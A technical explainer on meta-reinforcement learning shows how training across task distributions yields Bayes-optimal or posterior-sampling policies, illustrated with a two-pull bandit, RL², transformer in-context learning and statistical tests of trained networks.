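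Suppose training draws an environment $\theta$ from a distribution $p(\theta)$, and a policy $\pi$ then acts in it for $H$ steps from a fixed starting state. The policy sees its whole history $h_t = (s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)$ but never $\theta$. In a given environment, a complete history $h$ has probability

$$\Pr(h \mid \theta,\pi) = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

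The policy's factors do not contain $\theta$, so they come out of the average over environments:

$$\Pr(h \mid \pi) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \int p(\theta) \prod_{t} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t;\theta)\, d\theta = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,b_t,a_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after $h_t$, starting from $b_0 = p$. The last step works because each posterior predictive probability $P$ is a ratio of two integrals, one covering the first $t+1$ transitions and one covering the first $t$. Multiplying the ratios cancels everything except the full integral.

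The right-hand side is the probability of the same history in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The history also has the same discounted return $G(h)$ in both cases, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid \theta,\pi]\,\big] = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi)\, G(h) = V^\pi(s_0,b_0)$$

This holds for every policy, so a policy that maximises one side also maximises the other. If the rewards are unknown too, the same argument works with each reward counted as part of the next observation.

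The two-pull bandit confirms this. The best plan earns $0.55 + 0.45p + p^2$ for a given $p$, and averaging this over the uniform prior gives 1.108, the same value that backward induction gave. A designer could therefore find the best plan by playing each of the six plans on many random bandits and comparing average totals. The gap between 1.108 and 1.10 is small, so each plan needs about 60,000 bandits before the gap is twice its standard error.

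The policy must get information about $\theta$ only from its history. If the network's input included a task label, training would instead push the policy towards 1.3025, the value for an agent that knows $p$. The objective also does not constrain what the policy does after histories it never produces.

### Why training needs no belief tree

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) explains how training samples from the posterior without computing it. Each training task has a definite $\theta$, which the network doesn't see. Among the tasks that produce a history $h$, values of $\theta$ occur in proportion to $b_h(\theta)$, as they do in BAMCP's simulations. Ortega and colleagues call such samples "Bayes-filtered". BAMCP uses them for a single decision, while training stores what is learned from them in the network's weights.

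In the two-pull bandit, a network that learns the average result of each action after each history will therefore estimate B's average result as 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss, and can compare these with 0.55 for A. It reaches the correct estimates without representing a Beta distribution.

Averaging replaces the expectations in the belief tree, but the maxima require the policy to improve, and the order of those improvements matters. Suppose the network still chooses its second pull at random. Starting with A is worth 1.075 and starting with B only 1.025, because the network doesn't yet use the result of pulling B. B becomes the better start only once the network has learned to keep it after a win and drop it after a loss. If the network settles on A too early, it stops producing the histories it needs to learn this, and its expected total reward stays at 1.10.

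Ortega and colleagues guard against this in their template for training a Bayes-optimal agent. The network outputs an estimated value $q_t(a)$ for each action $a$. Training reduces the squared difference between $q_t(a_t)$ and $r_t + q_{t+1}(a_{t+1})$, the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action. The agent picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta q_t(a)}$. The designer starts with $\beta = 0$, which makes all actions equally likely, and slowly raises it until the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. This gives the estimates time to become accurate before the agent relies heavily on them. Designers usually have to find a good schedule for $\beta$ by trial and error.

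### Prediction and log loss

The argument is simpler for prediction, where the network's outputs do not affect what happens next. Let $P(x_{1:n} \mid \theta)$ be the probability that source $\theta$ produces the sequence $x_{1:n}$. Averaged over the sources, a sequence has probability $\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, P(x_{1:n} \mid \theta)$. Its conditional probabilities $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ are the Bayesian predictions, which weight each source by its posterior probability. Training uses the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's predictor $\rho$ gave to what happened. The expected log loss is

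$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[-\log \rho(x_{1:n})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[-\log \xi(x_{1:n})\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first term does not depend on the network, so training cannot reduce it. The second is zero only if $\rho$ equals $\xi$. The Bayesian predictor is therefore the unique optimum. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) also shows this.

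For two tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, the irreducible loss is 1.330 nats. A predictor without memory does best by giving each result probability 1/2, for a total loss of 1.386. The difference of 0.057 is the KL term. It comes entirely from the second toss, where the Bayesian predictor gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the first result. A predictor given the bias would have an average loss of 1.000, so the other 0.330 of the irreducible loss comes from not knowing the bias.

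When there are finitely many sources, the mixture $\xi$ includes the true source $\theta^*$ with weight $p(\theta^*)$, so its total loss exceeds that of an informed predictor by at most $\log(1/p(\theta^*))$, however long the sequence. With 1,000 equally likely sources, the excess is at most about 6.9 nats.

A designer can also use log loss to train an agent to imitate experts, but this leads to a different policy. The designer needs to know the best policy for each training task, and trains the network to predict that expert's next action from a history produced by the network's own actions. The network is not told which task it is in, so its best prediction is the average of the experts' choices, weighted by the posterior probability of each task. In the two-pull bandit, the expert pulls B whenever $p$ exceeds 0.55, so the network learns to start with B 45 per cent of the time. This is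 posterior sampling, which earns 1.074. Ortega and colleagues present it as a separate template, easier to train than the Bayes-optimal one because the expert supplies the target at every step.

### RL² and the memory of a recurrent network

A network can act on its history only if it has some memory of it. A recurrent network's memory is its hidden state, a vector of numbers that has to hold a sufficient statistic for Bayes-optimal play. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias is unknown. After up to ten tosses, there are 2,047 possible sequences but only 66 possible pairs of head and tail counts. They trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. In a two-dimensional projection, its hidden states formed a grid much like the grid of counts. However, log loss does not require a network to merge sequences with the same counts, because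 a network that keeps heads-tails and tails-heads apart can predict just as well.

RL² puts the same idea to work for agents. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, published versions of the method in the same month. In the version by Duan and colleagues, training goes as follows:

1. Draw an MDP from the training distribution and set the hidden state to its initial value.
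2. At each step, give the network the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network updates its hidden state and outputs action probabilities.
3. When an episode ends, return the agent to a starting state in the same MDP but keep the hidden state.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to change the weights so as to raise the total reward over all of them. Then draw a new MDP.

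The name refers to two learning processes. The slow one changes the weights during training, while the fast one takes place in the hidden state and continues when the weights are fixed. The objective contains no bonus for exploring, but as the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the agent has to explore quickly to earn more in later episodes. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward signal to check that the network was learning from its inputs, its performance fell to chance.

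Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits whose arms had independent uniform priors. The figures are average total rewards over 1,000 bandits:

| Arms | Pulls | Gittins index | Posterior sampling | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 438.9 |

RL² slightly exceeds the Gittins index in two rows. The index assumes endless play, and *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) notes that a trained agent can do better in short episodes by exploiting sooner, so these results do not mean that RL² beat the Bayes-optimal policy.

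The pattern was similar on random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for BEB, the best of the other methods. Over 100 episodes, it earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,939.5 of posterior sampling. In both experiments, RL² did best relative to the other methods when there was little time to learn.

Duan and colleagues also had an agent find a target in a small maze using only images. On average, its successful runs took 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it usually remembered where the target was. Sometimes it forgot and searched again. Results also varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

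### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

High scores alone don't show that a network has reached the optimum. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks directly with Bayes-optimal solutions on 14 tasks where those solutions are tractable. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted the next value from a source with an unknown parameter: three kinds of coin, three kinds of three-sided die, two exponential sources and two Gaussian ones. The other four were two-armed bandits with win-or-lose or Gaussian rewards. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten recurrent networks on each task from different initial weights.

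For prediction, the distance between a network and the exact solution was the KL divergence between their predictions, summed over an episode and averaged over 500 episodes. For bandits, the comparison used average rewards instead, because two optimal policies can choose different actions when the arms are equally good. By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the reference solutions. The bandit reference is not quite exact, because it used Gittins indices for episodes of a fixed length.

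Mikulik and colleagues also followed the ten networks through training. They measured the distances between all pairs of networks, and between each network and the Bayes-optimal solution, and plotted these distances in two dimensions. The networks behaved differently early on, then all moved towards the Bayes-optimal solution. They learned to handle some steps of an episode before others. Networks trained on 20-step episodes still behaved sensibly when an episode ran to 30 steps.

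The last test was whether a network and the exact solution also compute in a similar way. Each can be treated as a machine that moves from state to state as inputs arrive and gives an output in each state. In a coin task, the exact solution's state is the pair of counts, and the network's is its hidden state. Machine A *simulates* machine B if a fixed map takes every state of B to a state of A so that the two states give the same output and still match after every further input. Two machines that simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

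Machines with continuous states cannot be expected to agree exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how closely each could simulate the other. They first reduced the hidden state to the same number of dimensions as the sufficient statistic, between two and four. They then trained a small network to map the states of one machine to those of the other and measured two errors on new episodes: the distance between the mapped and actual states, and the difference between the outputs.

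Mapping network states to exact states worked well on both measures, so the exact solution could simulate the networks. Mapping exact states to network states was less reliable, and the mapped states sometimes produced clearly wrong outputs. The researchers suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may lead to two different hidden states, and no map can send one pair of counts to both.

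Another weakness of the state comparison is that, in many cases, the distance between mapped and actual states was no smaller for trained networks than for networks with random weights. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights is likely to give each history its own hidden state, so a trained map can recover the counts from that state even though the network has learned nothing. The trained networks differed from the random ones in their outputs.

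This limits what the successful direction of the test can show. If a map recovers the right counts from a hidden state, the exact solution's output for those counts is optimal, so comparing it with the network's output largely repeats the behavioural test. The reverse direction is more demanding because it puts a constructed state into the network and checks what the network does with it, but the results were mixed. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that the networks behave almost optimally on small tasks, and weaker evidence that they work like the exact solution internally.

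In a follow-up, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the hidden states closer to true beliefs. They compared RL² with an agent built much like variBAD. In the two-armed bandit, this agent's encoder output matched the exact belief more closely than RL²'s hidden state did, on both measures and in both directions. The same held in most other tasks, often when the two agents played equally well. An agent trained on rewards alone can thus choose the right actions even when its memory is less orderly than a belief.

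### Environments that change without warning

The exact solutions to these tasks need only a few running totals. Genewein and colleagues chose a harder problem, a coin whose bias changes at hidden moments. Predicting the next flip requires inferring whether a run of heads is chance or a sign that the bias has changed, and how much weight to give older evidence. The derivation still applies, because the unknown $\theta$ can stand for the whole pattern of changes and biases.

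There are $2^{255}$ ways, or about $6 \times 10^{76}$, to divide a sequence of 256 tosses into segments. For certain priors over the changes, algorithms can still compute the exact Bayesian prediction. One prior puts a change at the middle of the sequence with probability one half, then applies the same rule recursively to each half. Another allows changes anywhere, and the running time of its algorithm grows with the square of the sequence length.

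Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network on such sequences, including recurrent networks and transformers, with ten sets of initial weights for each. They measured the extra log loss compared with a predictor that was given every change and every bias. On data from the second prior, every network matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. On data from the first, the best network of each kind came close to the optimum, except for the simplest recurrent type, which did slightly worse. The other runs varied more, so success depended partly on the initial weights. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned to predict them.

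These networks learned from the training data that changes occur and how to detect them, without explicit information about the changes or a built-in detection algorithm. They also learned the particular prior in that data, and did worse on sequences much longer than those in training. The experiments cover only coin tosses, and only prediction without actions. Genewein and colleagues are optimistic about richer data but call this speculative, since there is usually no exact solution to compare with.

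### What the network and its training need

The derivation identifies the best policy, but a network reaches it only under certain conditions. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two: the model must be expressive enough, and the optimisation procedure must be able to find the global optimum.

To be expressive enough, a model needs enough memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor whose outputs ignore past observations cannot in general match the Bayesian one, however powerful it otherwise is. In the two-pull bandit, a policy that cannot remember its first result earns at most 1.10. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that saw only the last few steps, which did far worse. Extending the window to the whole episode almost closed the gap on some tasks but not on others.

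The number of situations a network has to distinguish also matters. Ortega and colleagues point out that this number stays small when many histories call for the same response, as with the coin's 66 counts. In the worst case, every history needs its own response, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

The training objective must also credit early exploration with the later rewards it makes possible. If training credits each pull only with its own reward, the two-pull agent should pull A first. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this by removing one ingredient at a time. They trained a language model to estimate action values in three-armed bandits and in small grids with a hidden goal, and scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an informed agent gets 1.

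With tasks that lasted 30 episodes on average, the agent scored 0.70 in the bandits and 0.67 in the grids. When the task changed after every episode, both scores fell to about zero, because nothing the agent had learned was still useful. Shortening the agent's memory had a similar effect. Removing credit for later episodes lowered the score in the grids to 0.41 but made little difference in the bandits. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that incidental details of the network's long input affected its choices, so the choices varied almost at random while it had little information about the task, much as in posterior sampling. An agent can therefore seem to explore on purpose even when its training never rewarded exploration.

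Training an agent to use memory improves its performance more than adding memory after training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compares language-model agents that have three attempts at each task. One agent was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and received a record of its earlier attempts only at test time. The record raised its success rate from 44 to 48 per cent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and from 55 to 60 per cent on Minesweeper, but lowered it slightly on a simulated shopping task. An agent trained with meta-reinforcement learning reached 56, 74 and 89 per cent on the three tasks.

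Even with enough memory and the right objective, training may not reach the optimum. Duan and colleagues showed this for their hardest bandit, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network matched the index when they trained it to copy the index's choices. So the network could represent a better policy than the one it had learned from rewards, and the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

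Kuo and colleagues built a bandit that clearly illustrates this kind of failure. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh arm, the "oracle", gives a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the best. In an episode of at least ten pulls, pulling the oracle first yields 13.55 more reward on average than trying the ten arms one by one.

For an untrained network, however, pulling the oracle lowers the expected reward. The oracle gives a reward of 0.55 on average, compared with 1.40 for a random ordinary arm, and its message is useless until the network learns to interpret it, which requires pulling the oracle. RL² had difficulty with this task, while the agent with the predictive encoder learned the optimal policy. Its encoder can learn what the message means even from random pulls, because the message helps it predict the other arms'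 rewards.

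## What transformers learn to do in context

A transformer keeps the whole history of actions and results in its input, called the *context*, whereas a recurrent network compresses that history into a hidden state. Using the context to adapt to a new task is called in-context reinforcement learning. The algorithm the transformer carries out depends largely on what it is trained to output.

### Three training targets

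*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods based on supervised learning. In one of them, *algorithm distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2023, the designer runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and records its complete learning histories, including the early episodes in which it performs poorly. A transformer then learns to predict the next action in each record. To do this well, it has to reproduce how the algorithm's behaviour improves with experience. On a new task, it can then improve in a similar way by using its own history.

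The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues introduced in the same year, learns from a different label. For each training task, the designer collects a context of $n$ actions and rewards and supplies the action $a^*$ that is optimal in that task. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(a^* \mid D_t)\Big]$$

where $D_t$ is the first $t$ steps of the context. Even a policy that acts at random can collect the contexts, because the label is the same whoever collected them. Algorithm distillation needs records of a learner that improves. DPT needs to know the right answer to every training task.

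DPT's best prediction is the posterior probability that each action is optimal, as in the expert-imitation template of Ortega and colleagues. In theory, DPT therefore amortises posterior sampling, given a flexible enough network and unlimited training data.

Training on return has the Bayes-optimal policy as its target, by the equivalence derived in the previous section. The two-pull bandit shows how far apart perfect training would leave these agents:

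| Training target | Policy after perfect training | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Next action of a rule that always pulls the arm with the higher estimated mean | The same rule | 1.10 |
| Optimal action, as in DPT | Posterior sampling | 1.074 |
| Return | Bayes-optimal | 1.108 |

More data would not help DPT here, because its label contains no information about the value of exploring. Always taking the most probable action, instead of drawing one at random, would help a little. Arm A is the better arm with probability 0.55, so the agent would pull A twice and earn 1.10, which is still less than 1.108.

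Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, study agents whose only task is to answer a question, such as which arm is best, within $N$ queries. The reward is zero until the end, when it equals the posterior probability of the most likely answer. They prove that the policy with the highest expected reward is also the best adaptive way of choosing queries. In their method, one transformer chooses the queries and a second, trained to predict the right answer from recorded histories, estimates this probability. Training therefore requires tasks with known answers but no explicit model of the evidence. Russo and colleagues report performance comparable to that of specialised algorithms.

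### How layers can carry out an algorithm

A transformer processes its context in layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions (attention) and then transforms the result. The number of layers is fixed, so it is not obvious that a transformer can reproduce an algorithm that runs for many steps.

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) consider algorithms that have a state, a rule for updating it and a rule for choosing an action. They prove that if these are smooth enough, some transformer can imitate the algorithm as closely as desired for a fixed number of steps $H$. The number of layers is proportional to $H$, and each layer computes one more state update. If the transformer's action probabilities differ from the algorithm's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation after every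 history, and total returns lie between 0 and $B$, their expected returns differ by at most $BH\varepsilon$.

Bayesian updating needs only three layers for any fixed $H$, because evidence adds up. After $n$ actions, the belief in a candidate environment $\theta$ satisfies

$$\log b_n(\theta) = \log b_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid a_i, \theta) - \log Z$$

where $x_i$ is the result of action $a_i$, and $Z$ is the same for every environment and makes the probabilities add up to one. Attention can compute the whole sum at once. It has no such shortcut for Q-learning, where each update starts from values that the previous update changed. The three-layer result puts no limit on the size of the layers, though, and the work of turning a belief into a plan can still be enormous.

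Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, give an explicit construction for a related task, estimating how good each state is under a fixed policy. The context contains a run of states $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$ and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and each layer changes the value estimates by

$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} K(S_{k-1},s)\,\big[R_k + \gamma v_l(S_k) - v_l(S_{k-1})\big]$$

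The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate for one recorded step, and the attention weight $K$ is larger for steps that started in a state similar to $s$. This is a version of temporal-difference learning, a standard algorithm, with each layer performing one iteration. Across 300 random tasks, a 15-layer network with hand-set weights became more accurate as its context grew. Xie and colleagues prove that such weights also minimise a training loss. Their convergence proof is more restrictive, requiring, for example, that over 95 per cent of each state's attention go to earlier visits to that state when the discount factor is 0.9. The construction also leaves out exploration, because the network does not choose the actions.

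A proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them. Wu and colleagues tested this by training six-layer transformers to copy an exact Bayesian planner, a bandit rule with an optimism bonus, and Q-learning. The average total variation distance between a trained network's action probabilities and those of the algorithm it copied was between 0.009 and 0.018, compared with between 0.41 and 0.76 for untrained networks. On histories longer than those in training, the distance grew by 0.013 for the planner, 0.010 for the bandit rule and 0.051 for Q-learning, the algorithm that cannot use the parallel sum.

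A linear map could recover the exact posterior almost perfectly from the trained planner's internal values, but the same test recovered nothing from an untrained transformer. This avoids the problem Mikulik and colleagues had, where random recurrent networks preserved enough of the history for a trained map to recover the counts.

### A tool-selection task with a known optimum

To see what a transformer learns from rewards alone, rather than by copying a teacher that already knows the algorithm, Wu and colleagues designed a task small enough to solve exactly. The agent has to identify which of four targets is the hidden one. It can call six tools, each of which returns one of three results with probabilities that depend on the target. Each call uses 1 or 2 units, and the agent can make two to four calls within a budget before it answers. A correct answer earns $\delta^C$, where $C$ is the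 total units used and $\delta$ lies between 0.96 and 0.995, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

The prompt states the prior, the costs and every tool's probabilities. These change from task to task, so the network cannot memorise a fixed sequence of calls. The hidden target plays the part of the unknown environment, and backward induction over beliefs gives the optimal policy. With belief $b$, $\ell$ calls left and budget $q$, a call to tool $e$ with cost $c_e$ is worth

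$$Q_\ell(b,q,e) = \delta^{c_e} \sum_y P(y \mid b,e)\, V_{\ell-1}(b_{e,y},\, q-c_e)$$

where $b_{e,y}$ is the belief after result $y$. A simpler rule, the *knowledge gradient*, assumes that the agent will answer immediately after the call:

$$Q_{\mathrm{KG}}(b,e) = \delta^{c_e} \sum_y P(y \mid b,e)\, \max_z b_{e,y}(z)$$

It counts the value of information, but only for the next answer.

An example shows what this leaves out. Suppose four equally likely targets form two pairs, and calls carry no penalty. One tool reveals which pair contains the target. Each pair also has a specialist tool that reveals which member is the target, but returns a random member if the target is in the other pair. A shortcut tool names the target correctly 55 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other three at random. After one call, an agent can answer correctly 50 per cent of the time with the pair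 tool or a specialist, and 55 per cent with the shortcut. An agent following the one-step rule therefore starts with the shortcut, and a second call raises its accuracy to 70 per cent. An agent that plans both calls together uses the pair tool first, then the specialist for that pair, and is always correct.

The tools in the experiment are noisier, so the differences are smaller. On 256 tasks, the optimal policy would earn 0.770 on average, the one-step rule 0.716, and the best sequence of calls fixed in advance 0.683.

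Wu and colleagues trained transformers under several rewards, using five sets of initial weights for each. The outcome reward was the task's own reward and came only with the answer. The one-step reward scored each call by how much it raised confidence and certainty, minus the call's cost, with no credit for later progress. None of the reward-trained networks received the optimal actions or the posterior.

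To compare the results, they chose 4,096 histories on which candidate policies disagree, before looking at any trained network. The figures below are average total variation distances from each candidate, so 0 would mean identical behaviour:

| Training | Optimal policy | Two-step lookahead | One-step rule | Entropy rule | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
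| One-step reward | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Outcome reward plus shaping | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |
| Copying the optimal policy | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

The entropy rule picks the tool that removes the most uncertainty per unit of cost, whether or not that uncertainty affects the answer. The optimal policy and the two lookahead rules are slightly softened, so they give some probability to actions nearly as good as the best one.

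Networks trained on outcomes behaved most like the optimal policy, while those trained on the one-step reward behaved most like the one-step rule. On 1,024 histories where these two policies clearly favour different actions, the outcome-trained networks agreed with the optimal policy 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for the networks trained on the one-step reward.

The shaped reward shows that feedback at every step is not itself the problem. It adds $\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$ to each step's reward, where $\Phi$ is a score for the current history that drops to zero at the end of the episode. Over an episode these additions sum to minus the starting score, which no action can change, so the best policy stays the same. Networks trained on the shaped reward earned 0.752 on average, against 0.710 for those trained on the one-step reward.

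Outcome-trained and one-step networks seem to encode nearly the same beliefs but use them differently. A linear map recovered the posterior from both, with normalised errors of 0.021 for the outcome-trained networks and 0.024 for the one-step networks. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of remaining calls from two to four without changing the evidence, the optimal policy's action probabilities changed by 0.204 on average. The outcome-trained networks' probabilities changed by 0.187 and the one-step networks' by only 0.021.

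This comparison allowed at most four calls, so it tests only short plans. Two-step lookahead is the second-closest match to the outcome-trained networks, and it is identical to the optimal policy when only two calls remain. In tasks that allowed six calls, these networks earned 0.019 less than the optimum, but they used more than four calls in only 5 per cent of episodes. A network's behaviour being closest to one of five candidates does not show that the network computes its choices in the same way.

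### How far ahead credit must reach

A further experiment kept the step-by-step scores and changed only how much credit an action receives for later ones. Let $g_t = \delta^{C_t} \max_z b_t(z)$ be the agent's confidence in its best answer after step $t$, reduced by the costs so far. Each call earns the change in $g$, and giving the best current answer adds nothing. With credit discount $\gamma$, training credits an action at step $t$ with

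$$\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\,(g_{u+1} - g_u)$$

If $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate gain in confidence counts, and the best policy is the one-step rule. If $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final confidence minus the current one. A correct posterior gives the true chance that the answer is right, so maximising final confidence is the same as maximising the expected outcome.

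In the example with two pairs, the pair tool raises confidence by 0.25 and the specialist then adds 0.5. The shortcut adds 0.30 and the best call after it adds 0.15. If the second call has weight $\gamma$, the pair tool is the better start when $0.25 + 0.5\gamma > 0.30 + 0.15\gamma$, or $\gamma > 1/7$. In the two-pull bandit, trying B is worthwhile only if the later pull has a weight above 6/7. Each situation has its own threshold, so a trained network's average behaviour can change gradually as $\gamma$ increases.

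Wu and colleagues trained networks at ten values of $\gamma$. "Wrong preference" counts the histories, out of 1,024, where the training objective does not strictly favour the action with the best expected outcome:

| $\gamma$ | Wrong preference | Agrees with optimal policy | Agrees with one-step rule | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 90.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.50 | 836 | 21.0% | 72.1% | 0.725 |
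| 0.70 | 482 | 49.0% | 42.4% | 0.737 |
| 0.85 | 164 | 76.7% | 17.5% | 0.744 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 87.8% | 8.8% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0 | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.750 |

The networks followed the objective closely. Their choices switched from mostly one-step to mostly optimal between 0.50 and 0.70, where the objective also switched for most histories. At 0.70 and 0.85, two-step lookahead was the closest candidate. Returns changed by only about 5 per cent over the whole range, so a designer who watched only returns could easily miss how much the policy had changed.

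### The same task in words

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The prompt described the task in English, with invented words for the targets, tools and results. The model answered each time with a single letter and wrote out no reasoning. They changed all its weights during training, then tested it on the descriptions used in training and on new wordings:

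| Training | Wording | Distance from optimal policy | Distance from one-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Familiar | 0.131 | 0.191 |
| Outcome reward | New | 0.178 | 0.245 |
| One-step reward | Familiar | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| One-step reward | New | 0.277 | 0.153 |
| Copying the optimal policy | Familiar | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| Copying the optimal policy | New | 0.104 | 0.143 |

The same pattern appeared in weaker form. After outcome training, the language model was further from the optimal policy than the small transformer was, and it was almost as close to two-step lookahead, at a distance of 0.155. New wordings lowered returns only modestly. When the researchers swapped the tool descriptions so that they no longer matched the tools, returns collapsed and every distance rose above 0.66, so the model was relying on the descriptions. Its problem was still easier than the one most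 software agents face, because the prompt stated exactly how reliable each tool was.

### Testing whether DPT samples from the posterior

In theory, a perfectly trained DPT is a posterior sampler. Chen and colleagues tested whether networks trained in practice behave like one by checking for two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

A posterior sampler's action probabilities depend on the history only through the sufficient statistic. In a bandit with win-or-lose rewards, this is the number of pulls and wins for each arm. Suppose an arm has produced a win, a loss, a win and a loss. Sorting these results into loss, loss, win, win keeps the counts the same, so a posterior sampler would not change its behaviour. A network that gives more weight to recent results would become more likely to choose the arm. For bandits with Gaussian rewards, another test replaced each arm's rewards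 with different numbers that had the same average.

The other is the *martingale property*, which says that the current probability of an action equals its expected probability after further observations. It holds because the agent's current belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after the next observation. In the two-pull bandit, a posterior sampler pulls B first with probability 0.45. If it does, it will choose B again with probability 0.6975 after a win and 0.2025 after a loss, which average to 0.45.

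Testing this requires a network to simulate its own future actions and rewards, but DPT predicts only actions. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, which makes it a form of algorithm distillation.

The transformers were small four-layer models trained on bandits with five or ten arms and histories of up to 500 pulls. Each sufficient-statistic test used 5,000 environments to check whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero. The tests rejected this in every case for all three methods. DPT's largest p-value was about 0.0002, and several were below $10^{-300}$. Each martingale test generated 5,000 imagined futures from a single starting history. DPT′ failed all of these tests, and GDPT failed all but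 two.

Sensitivity to order was not the only cause of these failures. When Chen and colleagues redesigned DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect them, both passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the replacement test, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

Some of these failures may not reflect how the networks handle ordinary histories. Fifty rewards in ascending order would almost never occur in training. The replacement rewards were also noisier, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.58 around each arm's average, compared with 0.3 in the training data. Neither change would affect an exact posterior sampler, but the networks were not trained on such histories.

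Even a perfect version of DPT′ would probably fail the martingale test, because it learns an arm's rewards only from tasks in which that arm is the best. In the two-pull bandit, B wins 77.5 per cent of the time when it is the best arm, so DPT′ would predict too many wins for B. Its probability of choosing B would then rise from 0.45 to 0.51 on average. GDPT avoids this problem by learning from ordinary rewards, so its failures are better evidence against posterior sampling.

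### What a rejection means

A tiny p-value shows that a deviation is very unlikely to be zero, not that it is large. With two actions and $N$ samples, the test statistic is

$$T^2 = N \left(\frac{\text{average change}}{\text{standard deviation of the change}}\right)^2$$

Suppose sorting raises the probability of one action by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 100 samples, $T^2$ is 1 and the p-value is about 0.32. With 5,000 samples, $T^2$ is 50 and the p-value is about $10^{-12}$, although the network behaves the same way. In the two-pull bandit, a Bayes-optimal agent that moved 0.001 of its first-pull probability from B to A would lose less than 0.00001 of expected reward.

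Regret is a better measure of the practical effect. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, even though its action probabilities differed and it failed the tests. A network can therefore perform well without sampling from the posterior.

Passing is no guarantee of good decisions either. The definition that Chen and colleagues use allows any fixed rule for turning an environment drawn from the posterior into an action, including one that ignores the environment. An agent that always pulls A meets it. A Bayes-optimal planner does not:

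| Policy in the two-pull bandit | Probability of B on first pull | Expected probability of B on second pull | Martingale test | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0 | 0 | Passes | 1.10 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.45 | 0.45 | Passes | 1.074 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1 | 0.5 | Fails | 1.108 |

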